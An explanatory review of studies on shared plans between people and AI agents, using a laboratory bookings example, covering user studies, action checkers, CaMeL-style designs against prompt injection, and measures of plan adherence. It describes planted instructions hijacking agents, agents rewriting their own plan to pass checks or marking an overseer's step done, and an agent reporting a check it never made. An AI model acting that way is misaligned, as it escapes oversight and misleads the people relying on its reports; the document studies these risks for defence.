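The reasons are probably the hardest part to supply, because the person giving the instructions often hasn't stated them. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing people's goals in a lasting record that AI systems can consult across many tasks. The researchers consider shared plans like Cocoa's useful for steering work within one task, and want the record to connect that task to the purposes behind it.

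The record would be a network in which each goal links up to the broader goals it serves and down to the steps that achieve it. One step can serve several goals, so the network need not be a tree. Seven questions organise the information about each goal. For the bookings, the answers might be as follows:

```
What       every genuine booking in the database once, old sheet intact
Who        the manager
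Who else   the laboratory staff
When       check on Thursday afternoon, load on Thursday evening
Where      the bookings sheet, the cleaned copy, the database
Why        prevent double bookings                 ENDORSED by manager
           stop using the old sheet altogether     INFERRED from her emails
How        the five agreed steps
```

The labels in capitals reflect the most useful part of the proposal. Molinaro and colleagues want the record to separate goals a person has set or endorsed from those a system has inferred, and to keep a history of changes. Here, the agent has guessed from the manager's complaints that she wants to get rid of the old sheet. That goal is labeled as inferred, so the agent should ask her before adding "archive the old sheet" to the plan.

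They want both kinds of goal because neither source is enough on its own. They cite a 2008 study by Bond and colleagues, in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important, so a system's suggestions could fill gaps. But a 2026 study by Chi and colleagues found that people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on goals written by an AI system, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated.

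The proposal would fill several of the empty rows in the table, including the goal and the reasons, though not all of them. An endorsement shows what the manager wants, but SharedPlans also requires the agent to take on the goal, and the labels don't record whether it has. Molinaro and colleagues warn that a system can have an accurate record of a goal and still act against it, and they call the layer "infrastructure for alignment rather than a solution to alignment itself."

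The paper offers an argument and a design but no trial of a working system, and it describes several expected difficulties. Most evidence about a person's goals comes from what she has already done, which may not show what she wants next. The manager's emails may fully explain why she complained in March but still be a poor guide to what she wants in November. It is also hard to measure how often a system guesses goals correctly, because people's reports of their goals are incomplete and change as they reflect.

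Privacy is another problem. A record of why each person does each piece of work would help an agent, but an employer could also use it to monitor staff. Molinaro and colleagues therefore want limits on who can see which goals. They also worry that a tool for helping people pursue their goals could become one for dictating those goals.

Somebody has to keep the record up to date. If the system asked the manager to confirm every change, answering its questions could take up much of the time she had hoped to save. If it never asked, the agent might keep planning around a goal she had given up weeks earlier.

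## Do people work better with an AI agent when they share a plan?

Reading a plan and answering an agent's questions take time. A shared plan can be worth that time if it leads to better results, less rework or more control over the agent. In user studies, people mostly liked planning with an agent and felt better able to direct it, but the evidence on whether they produced better work is mixed.

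### Clarifying questions in a spreadsheet

*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested a plan mode for Microsoft Excel with 24 regular spreadsheet users in February 2026. Each participant did one task in plan mode and a similar task in "act mode", where the agent starts editing immediately. Some participants built a personal budget and a schedule, while the others used large tables of data to choose a holiday and a film. They had up to 20 minutes per task, and both modes used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

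In plan mode, the agent could read the workbook but not change it. It asked about anything unclear, then wrote a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. The user could edit the steps, ask for changes in the chat, or run only the first few steps and look at the result.

| Average per task | Plan mode | Act mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
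| Turns spent refining the workbook | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Tokens (short pieces of text) the model generated | about 11,000 | about 17,000 |
| Different requirements the user stated | 6.5 | 6.4 |

Planning took users about a minute and a half longer but cut the model's output by about a third. Kumar and colleagues attribute this reduction to fewer refinements. Smaller workbooks may also have contributed, since the median budget had 4.5 tables in plan mode and 10.5 in act mode.

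Most of the shift came from the agent's questions. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions it asked, and 37% of their new requirements in plan mode came from those answers, compared with only 7% from reading the plan. In act mode, 35% of new requirements came up after the agent had already edited the workbook. The questions seem to have led people to state requirements sooner than they otherwise would have.

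Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first version of the plan, and only two edited it directly. Six ran part of a plan before running the rest. Yet 14 praised being able to edit or rearrange the steps, and Kumar and colleagues argue that such controls are valuable even when people don't use them.

The finished workbooks barely differed between the two modes. The median budget had 9 kinds of content in plan mode and 10.5 in act mode, and 22 participants were very satisfied with their plan-mode workbook and 23 with their act-mode workbook. The researchers counted what the workbooks contained but did not score whether the formulas were right, so plan mode could have prevented or caused errors that they did not measure.

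Participants still preferred plan mode on almost every question about creativity and collaboration. The preference was strong among those who built workbooks and weak among those who analysed data. Nine people who began both tasks with many requirements enjoyed act mode more. One participant said of planning with an AI system, "I might as well just do that myself."

The study's design and authorship are reasons to be cautious about the preference. The tutorial demonstrated plan mode's controls in detail, while act mode needed no such demonstration. The paper's first author ran every session and asked participants to explain their questionnaire answers, which may have led them to judge the new feature more favorably. All the authors work for Microsoft, which makes Excel and has since released the plan mode, and they acknowledge that this could bias their interpretation.

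### Changing the plan during the work

People changed plans more often in a study where they worked on their own research. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) compared their plan editor with an ordinary chat window. The 16 participants were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in computing or related fields, and each brought unfinished questions from a current project. They spent about 25 minutes with each system, and both systems used the same GPT-4o agent and tools for searching scientific papers.

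In Cocoa, participants could edit steps, take steps themselves and correct the result of one step before the next began. On a five-point scale, they gave Cocoa a median of 4 for how easily they could steer it, compared with 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower than the chat. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use, and both had a median score of 3.5 for usefulness.

Participants also spent less of the session looking over the agent's output with Cocoa (34%) than with the chat (54%). They spent 15% of the Cocoa session correcting the output or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% of the chat session trying to get it corrected.

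Participants edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans and added 12. This is a much higher rate of change than in the spreadsheet study, although a few people could have made most of the edits. Participants also made some changes after the agent had done part of the work. After seeing the results of a paper search, which were not available when the plan was first approved, one participant reran the search for preferred publications and then revised the later steps.

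In the laboratory session, most participants gave the agent every step, some because they were curious about what it could do and some because the session was short. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more steps for themselves, such as strategic decisions and close reading. One kept the step about a project's main innovation, reasoning that the agent could not be trusted with something nobody had done before. A short laboratory session may therefore underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves. But these seven had volunteered to continue, and they had no other system to compare Cocoa with that week.

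Unlike Cocoa, the chat window in the laboratory comparison had no editable plan, did not run steps separately and gave users no direct way to correct a result. Any of these differences could explain why Cocoa was easier to steer.

Mozannar and colleagues observed 12 people for an hour each as they used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft prototype whose plans users must accept before work begins. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. The study had no comparison system, so it shows how people used shared plans but not whether the plans helped.

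The prototype scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though only five of the 12 participants wanted to use it frequently. At least seven edited a plan before the work began, usually to add personal preferences. Three were disappointed that the system did not incorporate their changes.

Some participants also accepted results they had reason to doubt. One noticed that the agent was looking up ticket prices somewhere other than the aquarium's official website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that it had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was good enough. The second decision may have been sensible, since a missing recipe does little harm.

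Mozannar and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy, but with simulated users. The system answered 30.3% of 162 test questions correctly by itself and 51.9% with another language model acting as the user. The simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The result suggests how much a well-informed, attentive partner could add, but a busy manager may add much less.

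### Repairing faulty plans

None of these studies gave people plans with known faults. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people to repair plans for a team of four specialised agents. The participants, all from one industrial research laboratory, used language models at least daily. They answered questions such as how many chapters the Harry Potter books have on average. Each came with a starting plan, drawn as a diagram of linked steps, that could contain errors.

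Every participant repaired four plans with basic tools and four with an extended set. The basic tools let them comment on the whole plan and edit the diagram by hand. The extended set also let them comment on a selected part or have the model merge or split steps. The study therefore compares two ways of planning together and has no condition without a plan.

People found the extended tools less mentally demanding than the basic ones, with an average effort rating of 3.9 compared with 4.4, but they didn't answer more questions correctly. They got 33 of 52 right (63%) with the extended tools and 37 of 52 (71%) with the basic tools, a difference too small to show that the extended tools reduced accuracy. Completion times were almost the same.

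The finished plans scored about 2.8 and 2.9 out of 3 for containing the essential steps, but about a third of the answers were still wrong. Someone can check that a plan includes "retrieve the tuition fee for each university" without knowing whether the search agent will find the right fee.

A separate test without human participants suggests one reason commenting on part of a plan might not help. In the prototype, the model saw only the selected part when revising it. Zeyu He and colleagues gave a model arithmetic plans with a missing step and told it what to add. When the model rewrote the whole plan, 86% of the revised plans led to the right answer. When it rewrote only the selected part, 13% did, even after the researchers excluded revisions that no longer fitted the rest of the plan.

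Early in the session, participants often recalculated numbers or inspected the output of individual steps, but later they tended to accept results that looked plausible. Zeyu He and colleagues attribute this change to fatigue, which is believable given that sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes.

They also report that trust rose from 3.6 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, but the two scores come from different questions. The first was about the accuracy of information from language models in general, and the second was about the tools for merging and splitting steps, so the figures don't show that trust in either increased.

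### Plausible but wrong plans

The largest study, *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), directly tested whether people could tell good plans from bad ones. In it, 248 people worked with an assistant on six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulation, so no real money moved. Three of the six starting plans had faults.

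Across four conditions, participants either edited the plan or used the assistant's version unchanged. They then either approved and corrected each action or let the assistant carry out the plan by itself.

Some faults in the plans were easy to overlook. The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action, so a step that contained two actions could lose one of them. For example, if a user asked to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, a plan with both transactions in one step would look sensible, but the assistant might carry out only one. The tutorial explained the rule, but participants had to remember it while reading the plans.

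To measure whether trust matched reliability, the researchers asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as well placed if a participant said yes to a plan with the top expert rating or no to any other plan. Three of the six starting plans had the top rating, so a person who said yes to all six would be right about three.

In a study by Gaole He and colleagues, taking part in planning and execution helped people fix some faulty plans and wrong actions, and the assistant then performed better. But it did not make people's trust match the assistant's reliability. The researchers suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the assistant when it was wrong, though they did not test this by comparing plausible faulty plans with obviously faulty ones.

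Participation also put a high mental load on users and made them less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, users' edits made the plan worse. Asking everyone to review every plan can therefore do harm, particularly when the original plan was correct.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

The table shows which kinds of evidence each study provides. "None" means that the study did not measure the item with real users.

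| Study | Preference | Effort | Quality of outcome | Errors caught | Trust and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Plan mode, most clearly for building workbooks | More time, less refining | Similar contents, correctness not scored | None | None |
| Feng and colleagues | Cocoa easier to steer than chat | No clear difference in ease of use | Same median rating for usefulness | None | None |
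| Mozannar and colleagues | 5 of 12 would use it often | Good usability score, no comparison | None | Examples from interviews | Some users accepted results they doubted |
| Zeyu He and colleagues | Split among editing methods | Less mental effort with extended tools | 71% correct with basic tools, 63% with extended | Only indirectly, through final answers | Checking declined, no matched measure |
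| Gaole He and colleagues | None | Higher mental load for those taking part | Better overall, worse in some tasks | Users fixed some plans and actions | Taking part did not improve the match |

The most consistent finding is that people can feel more in control without getting a measurably better result, as happened with both the spreadsheets and Cocoa. The extended tools for repairing plans similarly made the work feel easier but didn't improve the answers. Feeling in control may be valuable in itself, but it is poor evidence that a plan is right.

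Gaole He and colleagues found that planning with an agent improved results and Kumar and colleagues did not, but they made different comparisons, so their findings may not conflict. In the first study, every assistant had a plan, and the researchers varied how much the user took part. In the second, they varied whether the agent asked questions and wrote a plan at all.

The type of task probably also explains part of the conflict. A currency exchange has a correct outcome, while a personal budget has many acceptable versions. Half of the starting plans in the currency exchange study were also faulty, so users had plenty to fix. Task type could also explain why people edited Cocoa's plans more often than the spreadsheet plans, since researchers working on their own projects know things the agent doesn't. In addition, the spreadsheet agent had already asked its questions, which left less to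 correct.

The age of the models may also matter, because users reviewing plans from newer models have fewer mistakes to find. Zeyu He and colleagues had three models write plans for the same 200 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and 16 that the program couldn't read, GPT-4o-mini wrote 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini wrote five.

That would fit the small effect in the spreadsheet study, where the agent used the newest model of the five studies. But no team ran the same user study with an older and a newer model, so the explanation is untested. Even with better models, agents would still need to ask people what they want. However well the bookings agent plans, it can't work out that the two Chens are different people if nothing in the sheet shows it.

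### Is approval of a plan informed?

A user's approval is informed if she understands the agent's planned actions well enough to object to any she doesn't want. In the spreadsheet study, 14 of the 24 participants left the first plan unchanged, which gives some reason to doubt that approval is usually informed. One participant in the Magentic-UI study reported being lenient about plans because of not knowing exactly how the system worked.

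Even a careful reader can approve only what a plan contains. Kumar and colleagues told their agent to leave out technical details so that plans would be short and readable. If the laboratory manager approves "remove duplicate bookings" in such a plan, she knows the order of the work but not the rule for deciding which bookings are duplicates.

People may have left the plans alone because the plans were good, and someone who has read a good plan has no reason to change it. Participants in the spreadsheet study had answered about four questions each before they saw a plan, so it already reflected many of their wishes. They then needed fewer refinements, and nearly all were satisfied with the workbook.

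This reply is plausible, and the studies can't rule it out, but a low rate of changes is equally consistent with careful review and careless approval. A user who approved all 200 of GPT-5-mini's plans without reading them would be right 195 times, and her record of approvals would look the same as that of someone who read every plan but missed the faults in the other five.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know which plans people change. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are faulty and a manager changes 20. If she changes exactly the faulty ones, her review works perfectly. If she changes four faulty plans and 16 sound ones, she has done no better than picking plans at random.

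Gaole He and colleagues came closest to testing whether people's approval of a plan is informed, and their result is evidence against assuming that it is. But half of their plans had faults, the tasks were not the participants' own, and the model is now old. A new study could use a current model and people's real work, with faults planted in only a small share of the plans, because people who see a fault in every second plan are likely to read more carefully than they would at work.

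Any careful reader should be able to spot some of the planted faults, such as a missing check. Others should require the user's own knowledge to spot, such as a rule that merges the two Chens. Researchers could also stop participants just after they approve a plan and ask what the agent will do in a particular case. If the manager predicts that the agent will keep both of Tuesday's microscope bookings when it is about to delete one, she approved the plan without understanding that point, whether or not she changed the plan.

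Until someone collects such data, it seems safer to treat approval as permission to start and to check separately that people understand the points that matter. Asking questions may be an easy way to do this. In the spreadsheet study, people answered nearly nine out of ten of the agent's questions but rarely edited its plans. In the laboratory, the agent could ask the manager about the two Chen rows before deleting anything and save the answer next to the step.

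## How can an agreed plan limit what an agent does?

Suppose the manager has told the agent that "Chen" and "Chen, L." are different people, and the plan now records this beside the rule that nobody may alter the original sheet. These entries limit the agent only if a person or a program checks its actions against them. The table lists six ways to do this, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Mechanism | Object of the check | Checker | Time of the check |
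|---|---|---|---|
| The agent screens its own options | Whether an option fits the plan | The agent | Before it decides |
| Planning and acting have different tools | Whether the agent has the tool it calls | The program that runs the agent | At every tool call |
| The user releases steps one at a time | The results so far | The user | Between steps |
| A separate program compares actions with the plan | Each action and its details | That program | Before each action |
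| The system fixes the plan before any model reads outside text | Whether an action is in the plan | The program that executes the plan | Throughout the work |
| The user signs a mandate | The signature and the exact terms | Whoever receives the agent's request | Before accepting it |

A manager who closely reviews an agent's work between steps may stop more mistakes than a badly written checking program. A designer can also combine several mechanisms.

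### Screening by the agent itself

A plan narrows the options an agent has to weigh, as Bratman's plan to fly home did. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) builds this into a design for an artificial agent. A compatibility filter, which Bratman had earlier called a filter of admissibility, first does a quick check of whether each option fits the agent's existing plans. If the booking agent thinks of sorting the original sheet to bring duplicates together, the filter should reject the idea before the agent considers how much time it would save.

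The filter is useful only if it is much quicker than full deliberation, so Bratman and colleagues accept imperfect filters. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the plan, and a "clogged" filter blocks some that are compatible with it. The conflict axiom in SharedPlans is similarly leaky because it covers only conflicts that the agent notices.

Some options that conflict with a plan still deserve consideration, because people and agents make plans without knowing everything. The design therefore includes an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reopens part of its plan and weighs it against the new option, though it may still keep the plan.

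The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie plans to replace a terminal's picture tube and brings a new one, but finds on arrival that the contrast is turned off. Reconsidering the plan is worthwhile here, because turning up the contrast is far cheaper than installing a new tube. In another version, Rosie finds that the old tube is repairable and works out that repair is slightly better than replacement. That comparison is complicated and takes more effort than the improvement is worth, so Rosie should have just replaced the tube. A less sensitive override would prevent the wasted effort, but it would also make Rosie more likely to replace a tube when the contrast was the problem.

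The filter gives the laboratory manager weak protection, because the same agent proposes the options, screens them and decides when to make an exception. Bratman and colleagues designed it to save the agent time, and they suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override after too much fruitless deliberation. This is sensible for Rosie, but it would let the booking agent decide how strictly to follow the agreement. An agent that runs on a language model may have no separate filter.

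### Different tools for planning and acting

A designer can remove some of the agent's options altogether. Kumar and colleagues did this in their spreadsheet prototype after early experiments with a single agent that had instructions for both planning and acting. That agent sometimes tried to edit the spreadsheet when it was supposed to be planning, or the plan when it was supposed to be carrying it out.

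One system uses two agents. The planning agent can read the workbook and display a plan, but it has no tools for editing the workbook. The acting agent can edit the workbook and read the plan, but the only part of the plan it can change is the status of each step. Both have access to the whole conversation, including everything the user said during planning. The acting agent takes over only when the user clicks a button to execute the plan.

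A language model can still output a command for a tool it doesn't have, but no program will carry the command out. That makes the restriction much more reliable than an instruction such as "do not edit yet". But the restriction applies only during planning. The acting agent has every editing tool, and separating the two phases doesn't limit its edits to the agreed steps.

The laboratory could divide the tools more finely. If the acting agent has one tool that reads the original sheet and another that writes only to the copy, the original is safe even if the agent misunderstands the rule. This works only if the agent has no other tool that can change the original, such as a command line with full access to the manager's files.

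### Releasing the steps one at a time

The same prototype lets the user run only part of the plan at first. Kumar and colleagues point out that this suits spreadsheets particularly well, because people can judge a half-finished workbook, whereas a complex program may not produce anything useful until all its parts are in place.

The bookings job divides naturally this way. The manager lets the agent copy and clean the data, checks what it removed, and only then lets it load the data and notify staff. She could add a tool restriction by withholding the database password until she has finished checking. Then an agent that misread the plan would be unable to load the data early.

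The manager judges results at the end of a step, so this mechanism limits how far a mistake spreads but doesn't prevent mistakes within the step. An agent permitted to clean the copy could also alter the original, and she would notice only if she checked the original. Mozannar and colleagues let users of Magentic-UI pause the work at any moment and adjust later steps, which would help if she were watching. But they also designed the system for people who run several jobs at once, who will often be looking at something else.

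### Comparing each action with the agreed step

A separate program can examine every action before it happens. *SecureClaw*, a system that Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, designed for agents that handle email, invoices and similar documents, works in four stages:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an invoice to an approver.
2. A gateway adds who is asking and in which session, and writes out the complete request in a fixed form.
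3. A policy engine, which holds the rules, approves or refuses exactly that request.
4. An executor confirms that the approval matches the request, is recent and has not already served for another action. Only then does it send the invoice.

The agent has no access to the email service, and only the executor can send email. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the request no longer matches the approved one, and the executor rejects it.

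Ma and Schmid tested the system against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in text it reads, such as an email. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and some runs included planted instructions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the planted instructions succeeded in 31.5% of 629 cases without the system and 0.6% with it. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and newer ones may resist more attacks without the system.

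Checking before the action matters because some actions are hard to undo. *Environment Steering* (2026), which describes another checking system, notes that examining a tool's inputs before execution avoids having to reverse the action. In the laboratory, the agent can't recall a notice that the staff have already read, although it can restore a deleted row of the copy.

To run such a check, the laboratory has to turn each step into limits that a program can apply. For the second step, they might look like this:

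```
STEP 2        Remove duplicate bookings from the copy
may read      original sheet, copy
may change    copy, list of removals
never         change the original sheet
other cases   hold the action and ask the manager
```

Three actions by the agent during this step would lead to three different results.

| Action | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delete row 212 from the copy and add it to the list of removals | Permitted | Both files are among those the agent may change |
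| Sort the original sheet by instrument | Forbidden | Sorting changes the original |
| Look up Chen in the staff directory | Unclear, so the program holds it | The step doesn't mention the directory |

The directory might help the agent tell two people apart, but it might also contain private information that the manager didn't expect the agent to open. The program can't determine from the plan whether to allow access, so it holds the action and asks her. If she agrees, the program can add the directory to the files the agent may read in this step.

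Simple rules are enough for the first two rows, because the program only has to compare file names and types of action. Simple rules can't determine whether an email to the staff is a "notice that the database is ready". A designer could use a second language model to judge this, which can interpret ordinary wording but will sometimes be wrong.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a fairly accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if the agent rarely leaves the plan. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions during the bookings job, and two are outside the agreed scope. If the checker catches 90% of such actions and wrongly flags 5% of the others (both rates are invented), it will flag about 12 actions on average, and about 10 of those will be false alarms.

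- Of the two actions outside the scope, the checker flags 2 × 0.9, or 1.8 on average.
- Of the other 198 actions, it flags 198 × 0.05, or 9.9 on average.
- The manager therefore sees about 11.7 flags, and 1.8 ÷ 11.7, or about 15%, are real.

More generally, let p be the share of actions outside the scope, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags:

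```
share of flags that are real = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))
```

Catching every out-of-scope action would raise the share of flags that are real to only 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. The share falls when the agent behaves better. If only two in 2,000 actions were out of scope, fewer than 2% of the flags would be real.

The manager can answer a dozen questions, but if about six in seven are pointless, she may stop reading them. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, call this prompt fatigue and propose sorting actions by risk. Reading public or internally open data would need only a basic check. Changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted data. Sending email, moving money and other irreversible or externally visible actions would need the full checks and stronger approval.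 Tallam and Miller work for a security company and report no trial of the scheme.

The arithmetic still supports the general idea. Suppose 150 of the 198 harmless actions only read files that the plan names, so an exact rule can pass them without error. The checker then wrongly flags 5% of the remaining 48, or 2.4 actions. If it still examines both bad actions, 43% of its flags are correct.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes agents that need human approval only for actions that fail a policy check. One of them, Prudentia, also plans its work to avoid failing these checks, so it asks for approval less often. The evaluation assumes that a person would review and stop every consequential action caused by an attack. A manager tired of approval prompts may fail to do this, so fewer and better questions help protect against attacks as well as being more convenient.

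### Fixing the plan before reading the data

The notes column of the bookings sheet may contain an old message to a colleague, such as "delete everything below this line". An agent that plans while reading the sheet could take this as an instruction. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents this by completing the plan before any model sees the sheet.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A privileged language model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the data and extracts information from it but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and applies security rules to each tool call. For the laboratory, the program might be:

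```python
copy = copy_sheet("bookings")
for pair in possible_duplicates(copy):
    if same_booking(pair):           # quarantined model answers yes or no
        remove_row(copy, pair.second)
wait_for_check("manager")
load_database(copy)
notify_staff()
```

The old note can't add an action to this program. At worst, it could lead the quarantined model to answer "yes" for a pair that isn't a duplicate, so the manager's check still matters.

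Agents complete fewer tasks when a plan limits what they can do. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, and they attribute many of the failures to rules that treat all untrusted data as equally risky. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. Both CaMeL and their own extension of it blocked another 17 tasks, and 22 failed under both systems because the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

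*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models in teams where one agent gives work to others. On 112 tasks from a benchmark of industrial work, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no security rules, so strict rules can't explain the loss. The paper attributes most of the failures to the plan itself, because agents sometimes discovered that they needed an extra action only after seeing some data.

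On a separate benchmark that extends AgentDojo to teams of agents, CaMeL cut the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5. The strongest models therefore gained little on this test, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that other attacks might succeed against GPT-5.5. CaMeL's advantage is that its restriction on new actions doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks.

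Fixing the plan in advance is harder when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote the whole plan before any model saw the screen, with branches for situations such as an unexpected cookie banner. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four on the AgentDojo benchmark. With the plan fixed, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 57% of its performance when it had five attempts at each task and needed one success, but 28% when it had a single attempt.

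Foerster and colleagues mention that users could inspect or approve such a plan before it runs. In practice, few users could do this, because the average plan was 213 lines of code. A shared plan for this kind of agent would need a short version for the user, and someone would have to check that it matched the full plan.

A program can do some of the reading. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, turns the plan into a map of every order in which its steps could happen, then checks rules against the map before the agent does anything. Two rules for the bookings job could be:

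```
A[ not load  UNTIL  check ]
    On every path, no load happens until the check has happened.

AG( step_fails  →  AF tell_manager )
    On every path, a message to the manager eventually follows a failed step.
```

The second rule expresses the duty to notify a partner, which Levesque and colleagues derived from joint commitment. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker produces a path that breaks that rule, and the privileged model uses the path to repair the plan.

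Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for a computer security team, such as requiring approval before disconnecting a machine, and a faulty plan for each. CaMeLoT caught all seven faults, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL's own checks can't easily express, so the comparison shows what the extension adds but not how often it would be useful. CaMeLoT can't check everything in advance, because some facts emerge only during the work. It could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security rules for AgentDojo in full and left others to CaMeL's checks during execution. In the laboratory, it could confirm that the plan waits for the manager's check, but not that she had read the list.

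### Signing a mandate

A signed mandate lets whoever receives an agent's request check that the user has permitted it. The manager's computer signs the exact text of the mandate with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature is hers and that nobody has changed the text since. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, uses signed mandates for purchases, so a shop or payment provider doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what the buyer wanted.

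For the database load, the mandate could be:

```
agent         bookings agent
action        load one file into the equipment database
file          bookings-clean, fingerprint 7c41...
valid         once, until Thursday 22:00
signed by     manager
```

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file's contents. If the agent changes the cleaned copy after the manager's check, the code no longer matches and the database rejects the load. The mandate therefore limits her approval to the rows she checked, which the words "load the cleaned copy" alone would not do. The limits on time and number of uses stop the agent from reusing the same permission next month.

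SecureClaw also binds an approval to one exact request, but only its own trusted components hold the key for checking it. A signature is more useful when somebody else owns the database, such as the university's computing service. Both checks cover only what the text contains, so a signature is still valid if the manager signs a mandate for a file she hasn't read.

### When the plan permits too much

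All six mechanisms could let the agent delete the booking that belongs to Chen's colleague if the plan's only instruction is "remove duplicate bookings". The deletion is part of the agreed step, affects a file the agent may change and uses a tool it is supposed to have. Ma and Schmid say such failures remain even when their system works as designed, because a policy can be too coarse to exclude an action on the wrong object.

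The manager and the agent can make the plan more precise where a mistake would matter. Besides defining a duplicate, they could require the agent to stop before deleting more than 50 rows. A program can count deletions exactly, but it can't always decide whether two rows refer to the same person.

A plan can also be too precise. If it listed every file the agent could read and every command it could run, ordinary work would keep requiring exceptions, and she would be back to answering mostly pointless questions. It seems best for the plan to be precise about deletions, the original sheet and anything that leaves the laboratory, and to let the agent choose how to compare rows.

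### When the agent can rewrite the plan

Checking an agent's actions against a plan limits the agent only if it can't change the plan on its own. The Agent Client Protocol lets an agent add, remove or modify entries in its plan, and the editor then replaces the old version. This is reasonable for displaying progress, but not if the laboratory's checking program uses that list as the agreement. The agent could decide that sorting the original sheet would help, add that step and carry it out, and the action would pass the check.

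The agent may be keeping its list accurate, as it is meant to under the protocol, rather than trying to escape the agreement. Either way, the manager now has a plan that describes what the agent does instead of limiting it.

The approved version therefore has to be stored where the agent can't change it, and the checking program has to read that version. The acting agent built by Kumar and colleagues nearly meets this requirement, since it can read the plan but change only the status of the plan's steps. For the bookings job, even that would be too much freedom, because an agent that could mark "manager checks the removals" as done could release the load. Only the manager should be able to change the status of her own step.

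### Letting the plan change safely

A plan that nobody can change can also cause problems. Peters-Gill and colleagues found cases where an agent couldn't get data for the requested machine or period and returned data for a similar one. The plan didn't provide for this, so the higher-level agent sometimes continued with the wrong data. In the laboratory, an agent following a rigid plan might load last year's bookings because this year's sheet was missing. It would have followed every step but failed to do what the manager agreed to.

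Plans also need to change when people learn something from the results, as in the Cocoa study, or when a step proves impossible, as with the 300 unreadable rows.

A plan can allow for surprises by including branches agreed in advance, such as "if any rows are unreadable, stop and write to the manager". This keeps the plan fixed but makes it longer, and the branches cover only the surprises somebody thought of. Adding one more line can cover everything else by telling the agent to stop and ask.

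A system can also plan one action at a time while hiding untrusted data from the planner, as in Fides, a design by Costa and colleagues. When Foerster and colleagues adapted Fides to work on screens, it completed 40 of 60 tasks within five attempts, compared with 39 for their version of CaMeL. The CaMeL version used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent, but Fides used about 30 times as many because it calls the planner again with the full history at every step.

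For most shared work, recording a change as a proposal, as in the entry about the damaged file, is probably simpler. The approved plan stays in force until the manager accepts the change, and the agent can continue with anything that plan permits. SecureClaw supports this approach because, when it refuses an action, it can suggest a safe alternative, such as saving a draft and asking for approval.

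If the agent asked the manager about every change, she would again face too many questions, so they can agree on which changes need her approval. The agent could change how it compares rows without asking, and it could stop early as long as it told her. It would need her approval to open another file, change the goal, do something it can't undo, or remove a check.

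## Do AI agents do what their plans say?

Many agents work without a program that checks each action against the plan, so their users depend on plan adherence. This is how closely an agent's actions match the steps and limits it agreed to. Plan adherence has four parts, which researchers can measure separately. Each row of the table describes a different run of the bookings job in which the agent fails only one part.

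| Part it fails | What happens in the run |
|---|---|
| Agreed steps carried out | The agent never notifies the staff, and reports that it didn't |
| Order kept | The agent loads the data on Wednesday, the manager checks the removals on Thursday, and the agent reports both dates correctly |
| Unagreed actions avoided | The agent completes the job but also sorts the original sheet, and mentions this in its report |
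| Status reported truthfully | The agent completes the five steps in order and does nothing else, but reports a comparison of the database with the cleaned copy that it never made |

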